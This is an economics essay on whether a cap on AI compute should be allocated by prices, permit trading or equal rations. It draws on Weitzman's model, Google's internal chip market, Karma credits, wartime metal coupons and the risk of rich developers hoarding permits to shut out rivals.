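Equal rations also suit companies less well than households. A household has a fairly definite number of people, but a company can split into three and claim three rations. Needs probably differ much more among companies than among households buying bread, which favours prices.

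### Buyers who cannot raise the money

In Weitzman's model, a shortage of money makes people buy less, while in Che and colleagues' model it can stop them from buying at all, because nobody can spend more than a fixed budget. Each buyer can also use at most one unit of the good. With these two changes, an equal lottery without resale always does worse than a market, and a lottery with resale does better than both.

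For example, suppose a regulator has 40 permits for 100 developers. Half of the developers are high-value and could each earn $100 million from a permit, while the other half could each earn $60 million. In each half, 25 developers are well funded and can pay up to what a permit is worth to them, while the other 25 can raise only $40 million each.

| How the regulator distributes the 40 permits | High-value developers that end up with one |
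|---|---|
| Lottery, no resale | 20 |
| Auction | 25 |
| Lottery, with resale | 35 |
| Lottery for poorly funded developers only, with resale | 40 |

The auction price settles at $60 million. All 25 well-funded high-value developers buy a permit, and the other 15 permits go to well-funded developers that will each earn only $60 million from theirs. The 25 poorly funded high-value developers get no permits.

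Now suppose the regulator holds a lottery and charges winners no more than $40 million, so that everyone can enter. On average, each of the four groups wins ten permits. Without resale, half the permits stay with low-value developers. With resale, the 15 well-funded high-value developers that lost the lottery buy permits from low-value winners. The ten poorly funded high-value winners keep theirs, although they could not have bought one at $60 million.

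If the regulator can tell which developers are poorly funded, it can do even better by giving all 40 permits to them. On average 20 of the winners are high-value and keep their permits, and the other 20 sell to well-funded high-value developers. Che and colleagues conclude more generally that favouring buyers with little money can put a good to better use, even when helping them is not a goal, but only if they may resell it. Handing out permits by past use instead favours well-funded developers, since those that have used the most compute tend to have the most money.

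A ban on resale is never the best option in Che and colleagues' model, though it can be in Weitzman's, mainly because nobody in Che and colleagues' model can use more than one permit. Rations without resale do best in Weitzman's model when they stop rich buyers from taking a tenth or twelfth unit that is worth little to them, and a one-permit limit already prevents that. Compute is easy to divide, and a rich developer can use as much as it can buy, so Weitzman's assumption fits better on this point. Che and colleagues' assumption fits better for a small developer that can't raise the money for the smallest useful cluster of chips.

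A cheap, resellable permit will also attract people who have no use for it. The US Federal Communications Commission received nearly 400,000 applications when it assigned cellular telephone licences by lottery. Che and colleagues prove that as the number of such speculators grows without limit, even the best scheme with unrestricted resale does no better than an auction. In the example, the number of high-value holders would fall back to 25.

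They suggest delaying resale. Suppose the regulator charges $40 million for a permit and forbids resale for the first third of its life. By then only two thirds of the permit's earning period remains, so it sells for two thirds of $60 million, or $40 million, and a speculator makes nothing. Over its whole life the average permit earns $90 million, compared with $85 million after an auction. The initial charge is essential because if the permits were free, a speculator would profit from any resale, and the regulator would have to forbid resale for a permit's entire life.

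With only the 100 developers taking part, the regulator can do better, even if it can't tell which developers are short of money. It charges $40 million for a permit, taxes each resale at $40 million and pays $12 million to any developer that stays out of the lottery. Well-funded high-value developers that lose the lottery will pay $100 million for a permit. The seller keeps $60 million after the tax, which is a profit of $20 million after the price of the permit. If the chance of winning is 60%, entering is worth $12 million on average to a low-value developer, the same as staying out. About 17 of the 50 low-value developers enter and ten win. Those ten resell to the ten well-funded high-value developers that lost, so high-value developers end up with all 40 permits.

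A compute regulator could probably keep out pure speculators by admitting only companies that already train models. That would also keep out newcomers, which are among the developers most likely to be short of money.

### When a dollar counts for more in some hands

Che and colleagues assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021), in *Redistribution Through Markets*, drop that assumption. In their model, buyers and sellers differ in how much they value the good and how much they value an extra dollar, and the planner can observe neither. The planner wants the greatest total utility, so it may accept a less efficient allocation of the good in order to move money to people who value it more. With enough inequality among the people on one side of the market, price controls can produce more total utility than a free market, even though they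 cause rationing.

A 2018 draft of the same paper describes one such scheme, in which buyers choose between a high price that guarantees them the good and a low price at which they may get nothing. Dworczak and colleagues concluded in that draft that rationing buyers was never best if the planner could hand out cash instead, because the poorest people don't buy the good at all and so gain nothing from a lower price. They later revised this conclusion, but the reasoning is still a useful warning that cheap compute helps only organisations that have a use for it.

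This argument for rations is weak when the buyers are AI developers. A dollar may be worth more to a hungry family than to a rich one, but it is much harder to say why it should be worth more to Anthropic than to Google. If the government cares about how income is distributed among citizens, it can auction permits and pay out the revenue, as in Plan A. A government that can't make such payments has more reason to control prices. The 2018 draft finds that rationing buyers can then be the best policy, because the government has almost no other way to redistribute.

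### When profit is a poor guide to public benefit

In all of these models except Weitzman's, a good's value to society equals the buyer's own gain from it, apart from differences in what a dollar is worth to different people. Even Weitzman infers need from what people buy, after allowing for income. For a company, need in this sense is expected profit. But a developer could profit greatly from a use of compute that does little for the public, or harms it. It may also buy permits partly to keep them from a rival.

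Weitzman's method extends to this case. Let s be how much more compute than average a developer should have from the public's point of view, and let d be how much more than average it buys at the market price. The price loss is the average of (d − s)², and the ration loss is the average of s². Expanding the square shows that prices win when

Cov(d, s) > V(d)/2,

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how closely d and s move together. Put another way, when one developer buys a unit more than another, the public should on average want it to have more than half a unit extra. Weitzman's own condition is the special case in which s equals e, and need and funding are unrelated.

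In a hypothetical case, three developers are equally well funded. At the market price, a chatbot company buys six more units of compute than average, a drug-design firm buys the average amount, and a safety-testing institute buys six fewer than average.

| Public need of the chatbot company, drug-design firm and testing institute | Price loss | Ration loss |
|---|---|---|
| +4, 0, −4 | 2.7 | 10.7 |
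| +2, 0, −2 | 10.7 | 2.7 |
| −6, 0, +6 | 96 | 24 |

Prices clearly do better than equal rations in the top row. In the middle row, the market gives the most compute to the developer that should have the most, but gives it so much that equal rations do better. In the bottom row, profit directs compute to the wrong developer. Rations lose 24 there, which is still a large loss but only a quarter of the loss under prices. Perfect capital markets would not help in the lower two rows, because the developers in this example already have equal access to finance.

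If officials knew each developer's public need, they would not want equal rations either, because they could give the testing institute more and the chatbot company less. Weitzman leaves out such schemes because officials usually lack this information. Officials could sort applicants into classes, with one ration for testing institutes and another for chatbot companies, but they would still have to choose between prices and equal rations within each class.

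Officials who can judge public benefit well enough to set unequal rations can also use that judgement to adjust prices, as with Christoph's risk multiplier. Developers with the same multiplier can still show which of them has more use for compute by how much they will pay, which they cannot do when officials set rations. But developers that can raise money more easily keep an advantage. A regulator could counter that by giving poorly funded developers free permits, although some would sell the permits rather than use the compute.

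## Coupons and prices tried on scarce inputs, including AI chips

Weitzman's case for rations depends on some buyers having more money than others. An organisation that owns the scarce good can avoid this problem by issuing its own currency and deciding how much each buyer gets. Google does this to allocate AI chips among its engineering teams. During the Second World War, the American government issued manufacturers coupons for steel, copper and aluminium after a system of priority ratings had broken down. Both groups are closer to AI developers than households are.

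### Artificial money for computer time

Ivan Sutherland described an early market for computer time in *A Futures Market in Computer Time* (1968). Researchers at Harvard used an artificial currency called yen to bid for hours on a shared computer, and those with more important projects received more yen. Researchers got their yen back to bid again once their booked time had passed. This avoided the swings in demand that monthly time allowances tend to cause.

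Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) built *Spawn*, a market for idle time on networked workstations that used currency as a form of priority. But such markets remained mostly experiments. *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, 2005) observed that researchers revived the idea every few years but that it had never caught on. Amin Vahdat, one of the 2005 paper's authors, later co-wrote the paper on Google's market.

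### How Google prices its chips

*Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes a market that allocates several hundred thousand AI chips to Google teams that train models. Google has traditionally divided its chips into fixed pools, one per business unit, and revised the division every quarter or half-year. The market covers a double-digit percentage of Google's AI chips, and others remain in fixed pools.

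Google gives each business unit a market weight, which is its total purchasing power. The unit's administrators issue credits to their teams as a steady income. If a unit with a weight of 1,000 issues 2,000 credits an hour, each credit is worth half a standard unit in the market. If it issues 4,000, each is worth a quarter. Administrators can shift purchasing power between their own teams, but they can't increase the unit's total by issuing more credits.

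Engineers rarely bid by hand. They put their jobs in the team's queue, and software works down the queue, estimates what each job will cost and places a bid based on the team's balance and income. A team can set a maximum price for a job. The market clears about once a minute, at the lowest price where teams ask for no more chips than Google has available. Each team receives

x = min(d, b/p),

where d is the number of chips its jobs could use, b is the number of credits it bids and p is the price of a chip.

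| Team | Chips it could use | Bid | Chips when supply is 100 | Chips when supply is 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 600 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 240 | 48 | 24 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 12 | 6 |

In this example the price is 5 credits when there are 100 chips, and team A pays only 200 of the 600 credits it bid. If Google takes back 30 chips to serve customers, the price rises to 10. Team A then keeps all its chips but pays twice as much, and B and C lose half of theirs, without an administrator having to choose which teams give up chips.

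Sivan and colleagues say that credits are "not zero-sum" because an administrator can give one team more without taking any from another, but the chips are still limited. If team B's bid doubled to 480 with 100 chips available, the price would rise to 9 and team C would get fewer than 7 chips instead of 12, even though nobody had decided that it should lose any.

Some business units also own chips that they bought earlier, and this distorts the price their teams pay. A unit that owns s chips and buys z more at the market price p\* charges its teams

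p = p\* × z/(s + z).

If a unit owns 30 chips, buys 10 more at 8 credits each, and charges its teams the average cost, they pay 2 credits a chip. One of them might then run a job it values at 3 credits a chip while a team elsewhere is paying 8. The chips would go to better uses if everyone paid 8 and the unit's teams received the savings as extra income. A developer with free compute permits could make the same mistake by charging its own teams the average cost of its permits rather than the market price.

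### What the market changed at Google

Sivan and colleagues compare the market with a fixed pool of similar size, using one popular type of chip. On average, 93% of the market's chips were busy, against 75% of the fixed pool's. Low-priority jobs that run on whatever chips are spare took up 5.67% of the market's chips and 33.5% of the fixed pool's. Subtracting these jobs leaves about 87% of the market's chips doing work that the company had prioritised, against about 42% of the fixed pool's.

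The rise from 42% to 87% probably overstates the improvement. In the market, a job counts as prioritised once its team has won chips with credits. Some of these jobs would have run as filler in a fixed pool, and the new label did not make them more valuable. The overall figures of 93% and 75% don't have this problem, but they measure only how many chips are busy, not the value of the work.

The market also uses chips that used to be hard to lend. Google keeps spare chips for surges in customer traffic, and large orders of new chips arrive in batches before the units that ordered them start paying. Administrators of fixed pools were slow to return borrowed chips, so much of this capacity sat idle or went to low-priority work. The market can return chips within minutes. Over a ten-week period, borrowing from these two sources always added at least about 25% to the market's capacity.

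Engineers responded to prices without being told to. When Google introduced a new type of chip, its price was low at first because engineers had to adapt existing programs to use it. Word spread by chat and email, and the price soon rose almost to that of a comparable older chip. Google also added the new chips to a fixed pool at the same time, but they took much longer to come into full use there.

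The market also has drawbacks. It interrupts jobs "somewhat" more often than a fixed pool does, though Sivan and colleagues give no figure. In about 10% of cases, a team wins chips but can't get them in the location where its job has to run. Google accepts this because separate markets for each location had volatile prices. In about 1% of cases, enough chips are free but they aren't next to each other, and a 64-chip job may need a connected 4 × 4 × 4 block. Delays between the market and the software that starts jobs wasted 1.3% of capacity, part of which Google has since recovered.

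This is good evidence that a market can run at this scale, but weaker evidence that it caused the whole rise in occupancy. The people who built the market wrote the paper, and Google did not assign teams to the two pools at random. The market suits exploratory work and jobs that can wait, which are also the easiest to fit into gaps.

Its results are even harder to apply to rival companies, because Google's management decides how much purchasing power each business unit has and can give more to a unit whose work it values. The units do pay for their market weights in real dollars, which they could otherwise spend on staff or equipment, so a unit's budget matters. But we can't learn from Google's experience what happens when one buyer is many times richer than another and nobody can correct the difference.

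### Credits with a fixed price

Karma, which Midhul Vuppalapati and colleagues introduced in 2023, has credits but no changing price. As *Credit Fairness* (2026) describes it, each user contributes a share of the chips and is guaranteed a fixed fraction of that share on demand. Users earn credits when others borrow their unused chips and lose credits when they borrow. Those who have used the least in the past get priority.

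A compute regulator could adopt something similar to keep quota from going unused while still banning its sale. A developer that needed little compute this month would lend some of its quota to the others and have a stronger claim next month.

Karma works well only if every job is equally valuable, because one credit always buys the same amount of computing. Suppose two teams share two chips for two days. Team 1's work is worth 1 per chip on Monday and almost nothing on Tuesday, and team 2's is the reverse. Both ask for two chips each day, so Karma gives each team one chip a day, and each completes work worth just over 1 across the two days. If they could bid, team 1 would take both chips on Monday and team 2 would take both on Tuesday, and each would complete work worth 2.

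A team can hold back on days when its work matters less, but this can leave chips idle. Suppose two teams share two chips. Team 1's work is worth 0.4 per chip on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, while team 2 has only Tuesday work, also worth 1 per chip. If team 1 uses the chips on Monday, team 2 gets priority on Tuesday and takes both. So team 1 leaves the chips idle on Monday to share them on Tuesday, and each team gets a value of 1.

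With equal budgets and a changing price, a chip on Monday would cost 40% as much as one on Tuesday. Team 1 would buy both chips on Monday and 60% of one chip's time on Tuesday, and team 2 would buy the rest of Tuesday's chip time. Each would get 1.4.

Karma can also give too little to a user with one urgent need, even if all work is equally valuable. Suppose four teams share four chips for four days, and the first team needs all four chips on Monday and none afterwards. No team has used any chips yet, so Karma gives the first team one chip on Monday. It ends up with 1 of the 16 chip-days, although an equal share would be 4. In a market, the first team could spend its whole budget on Monday and would get all four chips if the others waited for cheaper days.

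Sivan and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that no fixed-price system of this kind can guarantee a user more than 1/n of its fair share, where n is the number of users. They compare these systems with a market whose users can predict their own needs and future prices. This foresight helps the market, but the example doesn't depend much on it. If the other three teams spread their spending evenly over the four days, the first team would still get about 2.3 chips on Monday.

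*Credit Fairness* reports another result for which predicting the future matters more. Freeman and colleagues showed that when users always have some use for extra capacity, as AI developers usually do, no rule that allocates resources as demands arrive can both be Pareto efficient (nobody could gain without someone else losing) and guarantee that everyone does at least as well as with their own share. The market in Sivan and colleagues' model achieves both because its users already know what prices will be.

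The model also assumes that no user is large enough to move the price. This is reasonable for thousands of engineers but not for five AI developers. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used 28% of the five leading developers' compute at the end of 2025, and a buyer that large could lower the price by asking for less.

Sivan and colleagues prove that their market is also approximately fair. A team that pays f times the average price over the long run gets at least 1/f of its fair share. For example, a team that pays 25% above average because it usually needs chips at busy times would get at least 80%. But a team's fair share is proportional to its purchasing power, so in a market that used real money, the same theorem would guarantee the richest developer the largest share.

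*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) reports an experiment with a different system, also called karma, in which users bid credits that they can't buy or sell. The highest bidders win and give up the credits they bid, which the system then redistributes among the users. Someone who gives way today can therefore bid more tomorrow. Bidding avoids the fixed price that causes trouble in Vuppalapati's version. The system would help a developer whose needs vary from month to month more than one that always needs more compute than its rivals, because the second would keep running out of credits.

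### How a team could cheat Google's market

Google limits each team's bids to what the team could afford to keep paying for the next two hours, and to no more than a set multiple of its income. These limits keep prices steadier and stop teams from saving credits for months and then spending them all at once.

Sivan and colleagues describe two remaining ways to cheat. The first works because teams bid for chips but pay only for jobs that run. A team could submit a job that is almost impossible to start, such as one that needs every chip of a certain type in one location. In the earlier example with 100 chips, a fake bid of 300 credits would raise the price from 5 to 10 and win 30 chips that the job never uses. Teams B and C would lose half their chips, and the cheating team would pay nothing.

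Google could charge for chips won instead of chips used, but then honest teams would sometimes pay for chips that the scheduling software failed to give them. Google could also charge each job according to how much other work the job displaced, but engineers would find those prices harder to understand.

The second trick uses a business unit's power to issue its own credits. Suppose a unit with a market weight of 1,000 issues 1,000 credits an hour for ten hours, and its teams save half of them. The unit then starts issuing only 100 an hour, which makes each credit worth ten times as much. If the old credits rise in value too, the 5,000 saved credits are now worth 50 hours of the unit's total purchasing power instead of 5. Google could reduce the savings to cancel this gain, but its engineers would then lose credits from their accounts because of someone else's decision.

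Company policy forbids teams from deliberately disrupting each other, and their shared employer can punish those that do. Competing AI developers would have much more reason to submit fake bids, so a public compute market would need to charge winning bidders for their permits even if they didn't use them.

### Why priority ratings failed in wartime

Before the United States rationed metals in the Second World War, officials rated military contracts by importance, and manufacturers had to fill the highest-rated orders first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) explains that the top rating, A-1, lost its meaning because officials could avoid blame for delays by giving it to every contract, and because contractors could pass high ratings on to their own suppliers. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, and later added grades above them.

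Officials could assign as many high ratings as they liked without giving anything up. The ratings ranked orders but did not limit their total. In January 1942 the programmes planned for that year came to about $60 billion, although planners thought the economy could produce about $40 billion, according to the official history *Full Tide of War*. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the country urgently needed escort ships to fight submarines.

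The War Production Board, the agency in charge of war industry, first tried to decide how much material each plant should receive. About 10,000 larger manufacturers had to report their needs and stocks to the Board. The scheme failed, and Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite earlier historians who blamed a shortage of staff and time, as well as opposition within the Board.

### Coupons for three metals

Its simpler replacement, the War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942), rationed steel, copper and aluminium and left other materials under the priority system. Seven government agencies, including the War Department, the Navy and an office for civilian supplies, would state how much of each metal they needed, and a committee would then divide the expected supply among them. By August 1943, fourteen such agencies were receiving metal in quarterly allotments, according to the U.S. Naval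 Institute (1943).

Each agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, which passed parts of it on to their suppliers. Orders for metal carried an allotment number, which served as a coupon at the mill. Contractors still paid for the metal. Cheating was punishable by a fine of $10,000, a year in prison or both.

The Board decided how much each agency got, while the agencies and contractors, which knew more about the work, settled the details. Google divides responsibility similarly between market weights and credits. But the wartime agencies lost nothing by exaggerating their needs, whereas a Google team that runs unnecessary jobs has fewer credits for later ones. In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27% more than the expected supply of 15.4 million. One aircraft office overstated its need for aluminium for two quarters and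 didn't adjust its production plans to the metal it received.

The Board allotted 16.7 million tons of carbon steel that quarter, still about 9% more than the expected supply, perhaps to press the mills to produce as much as they could. The agencies passed on allotments for only 15.9 million tons to their main contractors. For aluminium, they passed on allotments for 686 million pounds, well below the supply of 782 million. Landon-Lane and Rockoff infer that the coupons were not very valuable by then. Some agencies may have kept a reserve, but widespread unused coupons suggest the scarcity rent was low.

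### Did the coupons win the war?

For decades most historians gave the plan much of the credit for American war production. The journalist Eliot Janeway, the most influential of them, argued in 1951 that it had "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". Annual figures seem to support him, since munitions output rose from about $32 billion in 1942 to $56 billion in 1943.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff show that monthly figures don't support the claim that the Controlled Materials Plan sped up wartime production. The plan began on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. Their statistical tests find that growth in total output sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed around the end of 1943, with no speed-up when the plan took effect. Copper production had already peaked by then, and aluminium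 production peaked three months later. Production fell afterwards because the government ordered less.

The government announced the plan in November 1942, so manufacturers might have changed their behaviour before it took effect. Landon-Lane and Rockoff reply that a manufacturer expecting rationing would have had reason to hoard metal. They think high profits explain the surge better, and compare it to a gold rush in which companies hurried to make weapons because the government paid well for them.

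The timing makes it very unlikely that the plan caused the surge. But it doesn't show that coupons are useless in a severe shortage, because the shortage had mostly eased by the time the plan was running. The Army had earlier helped to ease it by cutting its supply programme for 1942 from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, under pressure from the War Production Board. *Full Tide of War* calls such cuts essential because no system of control could have made the original programmes achievable.

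The plan did not ration valves or motors, so there could be enough steel for every ship planned in a quarter but too few of these parts to finish them all. From February 1943 the Board had to schedule the production of scarce parts separately. Google's market sets prices only for AI chips and allocates memory, ordinary processors and network capacity in proportion, which works because AI chips are its main bottleneck. A compute permit would be of little use to a developer that couldn't get enough electricity.

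The government was also buying the tanks and ships, so it could compare claims for metal with a list of what it wanted. A regulator dividing compute among rival AI developers would have no such list.

American regulations still put priority ratings ahead of rationing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions* (1998), in force in 2026, permits allocation orders only when priority ratings can't meet defence needs or would seriously disrupt supply for a long time.

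### Research computers and commercial suppliers

Officials mostly use their judgement to ration time on public research computers. The US National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme gives researchers free credits and reviews larger requests more closely. Researchers exchange the credits for time on particular machines at rates set in advance. These rates don't rise when a machine is busy, so jobs wait in a queue. A researcher with a deadline can't outbid one who could easily wait a week, which is also a weakness of Karma.

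Cloud companies rely more on prices. Sivan and colleagues mention Amazon's spot instances, spare computers that customers rent at a varying price and may lose at short notice. Customers who need a guaranteed supply can reserve capacity in advance.

Chipmakers don't always sell to the highest bidder. In February 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company tried to allocate its chips fairly and avoided sending them to data centres that weren't ready. A buyer could therefore offer more money and still wait behind one whose data centre was ready.

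## Would trading gather permits in the hands of the richest developers?

Nvidia can turn down a high bid because it decides who gets its chips. In a permit market, each permit would normally go to whoever offered the most for it. The fear that this would hand compute to the richest developers rests on four claims:

1. Rich developers will outbid the others for permits.
2. They will do so for reasons other than making better use of the compute.
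3. Nothing will stop them from buying as much as they like.
4. The result will be worse than if nobody could sell a quota.

The first claim is probably true. The others depend on how many permits there are, who gets them first and how closely the developers compete.

### Where permits end up in an ideal market

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that when people can bargain freely over a right, it ends up with whoever values it most, no matter who held it first. W. David Montgomery proved a version of this for pollution permits in 1972. In a perfectly competitive market, the initial allocation affects who makes money from the permits but not who uses them.

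As in Bornstein and Bedi's model, free permits make a developer richer without changing how much compute it wants to use. Let V(Q) be the value to the developer of Q units of compute after paying for the chips, Q₀ the number of permits it starts with and P the permit price. The developer buys or sells permits until one more unit is worth exactly the price, so V′(Q) = P, whatever Q₀ is. If the government gave all 30 permits to C, the smallest of the three developers in the earlier example, C would sell 16 to A and 10 to B for $156 million in total. A, B and C would then have 16, 10 and 4 units, the same as after an auction.

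Trading under a cap can raise the largest developer's share of compute without giving it everything. In the example, A uses 46% of the compute and C uses 21% without a cap. With a cap and trade, A has 53% and C has 13%, because each gives up six units, which is most of what C had. A cap of 18 units would leave A with 12, B with 6 and C with none. The shares change because the example assumes straight-line demand. If a price rise made every developer cut its use by the same percentage, their shares would stay the same. It isn't clear which assumption better fits AI developers.

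Malik (2001) gives the textbook conditions for such a market: no firm can influence the price, trading costs little, and firms comply voluntarily. Developers must also be able to finance any purchase worth making, and they must not care how much compute their rivals have. Trading costs are probably low, since cloud companies already rent compute by the hour. But a few developers are large enough to move the price, some can raise money more easily than others, and developers compete for the same customers. Once a firm can influence the price, who ends up holding the permits always depends partly on how they were first handed out, according to *Enforcing Transferable Permit Systems in the Presence of Market Power*. A regulator that allows trade therefore still has some control over concentration through the way it first hands out permits.

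### How concentrated AI compute already is

By Epoch AI's count, five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, but they rent much of it to others, so its use is less concentrated than its ownership. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, recommendation systems and models that anyone can download and run.

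If a cap covered all AI compute, even OpenAI would start with a modest share. If it covered only the five leading developers, OpenAI would start with 28%, but the market would still be fairly evenly divided. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's share, adding the squares and taking the reciprocal. The result is the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated. For these five developers, it is 4.5 out of a maximum of 5.

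Compute is already becoming more concentrated without permits. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock only tripled. Epoch AI roughly projects that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and growth continued at the 2025 rates, they would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. The price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, probably because these two companies were buying so much.

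Well-funded developers are already outbidding others for compute. A fixed cap would intensify this competition, because a developer could add compute only by taking it from someone else. With the total fixed, OpenAI would need 40 to 60% of all compute in operation to quadruple its own.

### Three reasons to outbid a rival

An auctioneer can't tell from the bids why one developer outbid another. The winner may expect to earn more from the compute, be able to raise money more cheaply, or gain if the other developer goes without.

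Anthropic probably had the first reason when it agreed in 2026 to rent Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its rival SpaceXAI. Demand for Anthropic's models was growing very fast, and the company will pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of another data centre, according to Epoch AI. If profit is a fair guide to public benefit, a regulator should want this kind of trade.

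Even this kind of trade could greatly concentrate compute. The A, B and C example assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. But Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find substantial economies of scale in developing the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. A trained model can serve any number of customers, so a larger developer can spread the training cost over more of them.

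Suppose n units of compute are worth n² million dollars to whoever has them. If two developers have five units each, each developer's compute is worth $25 million. All ten units would be worth $100 million to either developer, so one would pay up to $75 million for the other's five, and the other would accept anything over $25 million. One developer would end up with all the compute, even if neither had cheap financing or wanted to harm its rival. This example fits serving customers less well than training, because producing twice as many answers takes roughly twice as much compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving customers and training in 2025, counting research as part of training.

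A developer with cheaper finance can win a permit even if its project is worse. In the earlier auction of 40 permits, some well-funded developers outbid others that would have earned more.

### Paying to keep a rival out

The remaining reason to outbid a rival is foreclosure value, which is what a holder gains by denying the rival a permit. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery worked out the logic in a 1982 article on patents. According to Salant's *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982), they argue that the patent system gives a monopolist reason to outspend its rivals on research even if the rivals are better at it.

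An incumbent could likewise buy permits to keep a competitor out. In a simple example, an incumbent earns 100 while it has a market to itself, and one block of permits is for sale, just large enough for an entrant to train and run a competing model. If the entrant gets the block, it will earn 30 and the incumbent's profit will fall to 40. The entrant will therefore bid up to 30, and the incumbent will bid up to 60 to avoid the loss. The incumbent would win at a little over 30, even if it planned to leave the compute idle.

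This happens whenever one firm would earn more alone than the two would earn between them, here 100 against 70. Some of the difference of 30 would have gone to customers through lower prices, which they lose when the incumbent wins. The rest might have been spent on duplicated work, such as training two similar models, and the public loses nothing if that work isn't done.

The incumbent has much less reason to pay if the two firms barely compete. A chatbot company, for example, would gain little by keeping compute from a drug-design firm. If the incumbent would still earn 75 alongside the entrant, it would bid only 25 to keep the entrant out, and the entrant would win.

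### Why foreclosure would often fail

Buying a single permit can't shut out a rival the way buying a patent can, because the rival can buy another permit. Suppose three blocks of permits are for sale and each is large enough for an entrant. To keep entrants out, the incumbent has to buy all three at a little over 30 each, spending more than 90 to protect a profit of 60. It would lose money unless it had a good use for the compute. Sellers could also hold out for a higher price, since the last block is worth far more to the incumbent than to any entrant.

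Whether an incumbent could profitably shut out rivals therefore depends mostly on how much compute it doesn't already control. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers used about 6 million of them. If an entrant needs a block of 100,000, the other 10 million would be enough for about a hundred entrants. No incumbent could buy all of that just to keep rivals out. But a cap that covered only the largest training runs, as Christoph proposes, might leave only two or three such blocks outside the leaders' control, and buying those could be profitable.

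It's also harder for several incumbents to keep an entrant out than for one, because each would prefer that another paid to do it. Say five incumbents each earn 20, and an entrant would earn 10 while cutting each incumbent's profit to 12. Together the five would lose 40, much more than the entrant's 10, but each would lose only 8, so none of them would outbid the entrant alone.

They could overcome this by acting together, or if they owned parts of each other. An incumbent that owned 30% of each of the other four would lose 8 directly and 9.6 through its shares, enough for it to outbid the entrant on its own. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that shareholdings and partnerships between companies are increasing across the AI compute industry, and warns competition authorities that such ties could help shut out rivals. Microsoft, for example, had invested close to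 $14 billion in OpenAI by late 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra.

Economists have also questioned Gilbert and Newbery's conclusion in its original setting. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, finds that when the outcome of research is uncertain, the incumbent gets the patent less than half the time. She concludes that persistent monopoly is much less of a worry than Gilbert and Newbery's analysis suggests. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) traces the disagreement to assumptions about how research works. In models where past research doesn't improve a firm's present chances, no firm can get ahead and all of them keep competing. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the outcome is certain and a tiny lead deters all the other firms.

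This is less reassuring for permits than for patents, because the highest bidder in an auction is certain to win. The entrant's model might still fail, but that lowers both bids by the same proportion. If the model has a one in two chance of success, the incumbent will still outbid the entrant, by 30 to 15.

There is some evidence that leading firms stay ahead in research generally. Kiedaisch cites data showing that firms ranked in the top 200 in 1976 still accounted for more than half of the top 200's research spending in 2003. This is consistent with foreclosure, where leading firms shut out rivals, but equally consistent with those firms staying ahead because they are better at what they do.

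AI developers' recent behaviour is evidence against foreclosure. SpaceXAI rented Colossus 1 to a direct competitor, and Google rents compute to OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with its own laboratory. But there is no cap today, so a competitor that was refused compute could mostly rent it from another cloud company, while under a cap it might have nowhere else to go. SpaceXAI was also probably the smallest of the five leading developers by compute, so it had less to protect than the leader.

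### When one developer can move the price

A large developer doesn't have to exclude anyone to distort the market. Hahn (1981) works out what happens when one firm can influence the permit price and the rest take it as given. He writes about pollution permits, but the algebra is the same for compute. The large firm knows that buying one more permit raises the price of all the permits it buys, so it stops when

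V′(Q) = P + (Q − Q₀) × dP/dQ,

where dP/dQ is how much the price rises for each extra permit it holds. If it is selling, Q − Q₀ is negative, and it holds back permits to keep the price up. The firm behaves like everyone else only if its first handout is exactly what it wants to use, so that it has no reason to trade.

In the example, A is the large developer and B and C take the price as given. If units are divisible, B wants 16 − P permits and C wants 10 − P, with the price in millions of dollars. That leaves A with Q = 4 + 2P, so the price rises by half a million dollars for each permit that A adds. One more unit is worth 22 − Q to A after the cost of the chips. Putting these into the condition gives

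Q = 12 + Q₀/4.

| First handout | A starts with | A ends with | Permit price | Value lost to A's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C get everything | 0 | 12 | $4.00 million | $12.0 million |
| Equal shares | 10 | 14.5 | $5.25 million | $1.7 million |
| By past use | 13.75 | 15.4 | $5.72 million | $0.2 million |
| What A would buy in an ideal market | 16 | 16 | $6.00 million | none |
| A gets everything | 30 | 19.5 | $7.75 million | $9.2 million |

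When A has to buy permits, its influence over the price makes the market less concentrated. With equal shares, A buys fewer permits to keep the price down, so it ends up with 14.5 units instead of 16. It ends up with more than 16 only if the government initially allocates it more than 16. The losses are also fairly small. With equal shares, developers would waste $1.7 million if they can trade, even with A manipulating the price, compared with $36 million if they can't.

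An auction doesn't guarantee that A will pay the full price. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero 2009) shows that a large bidder can do better by staying out of the auction and buying afterwards from the firms that won. A would then be in the first row of the table, with 12 units at $4 million each instead of 16 at $6 million.

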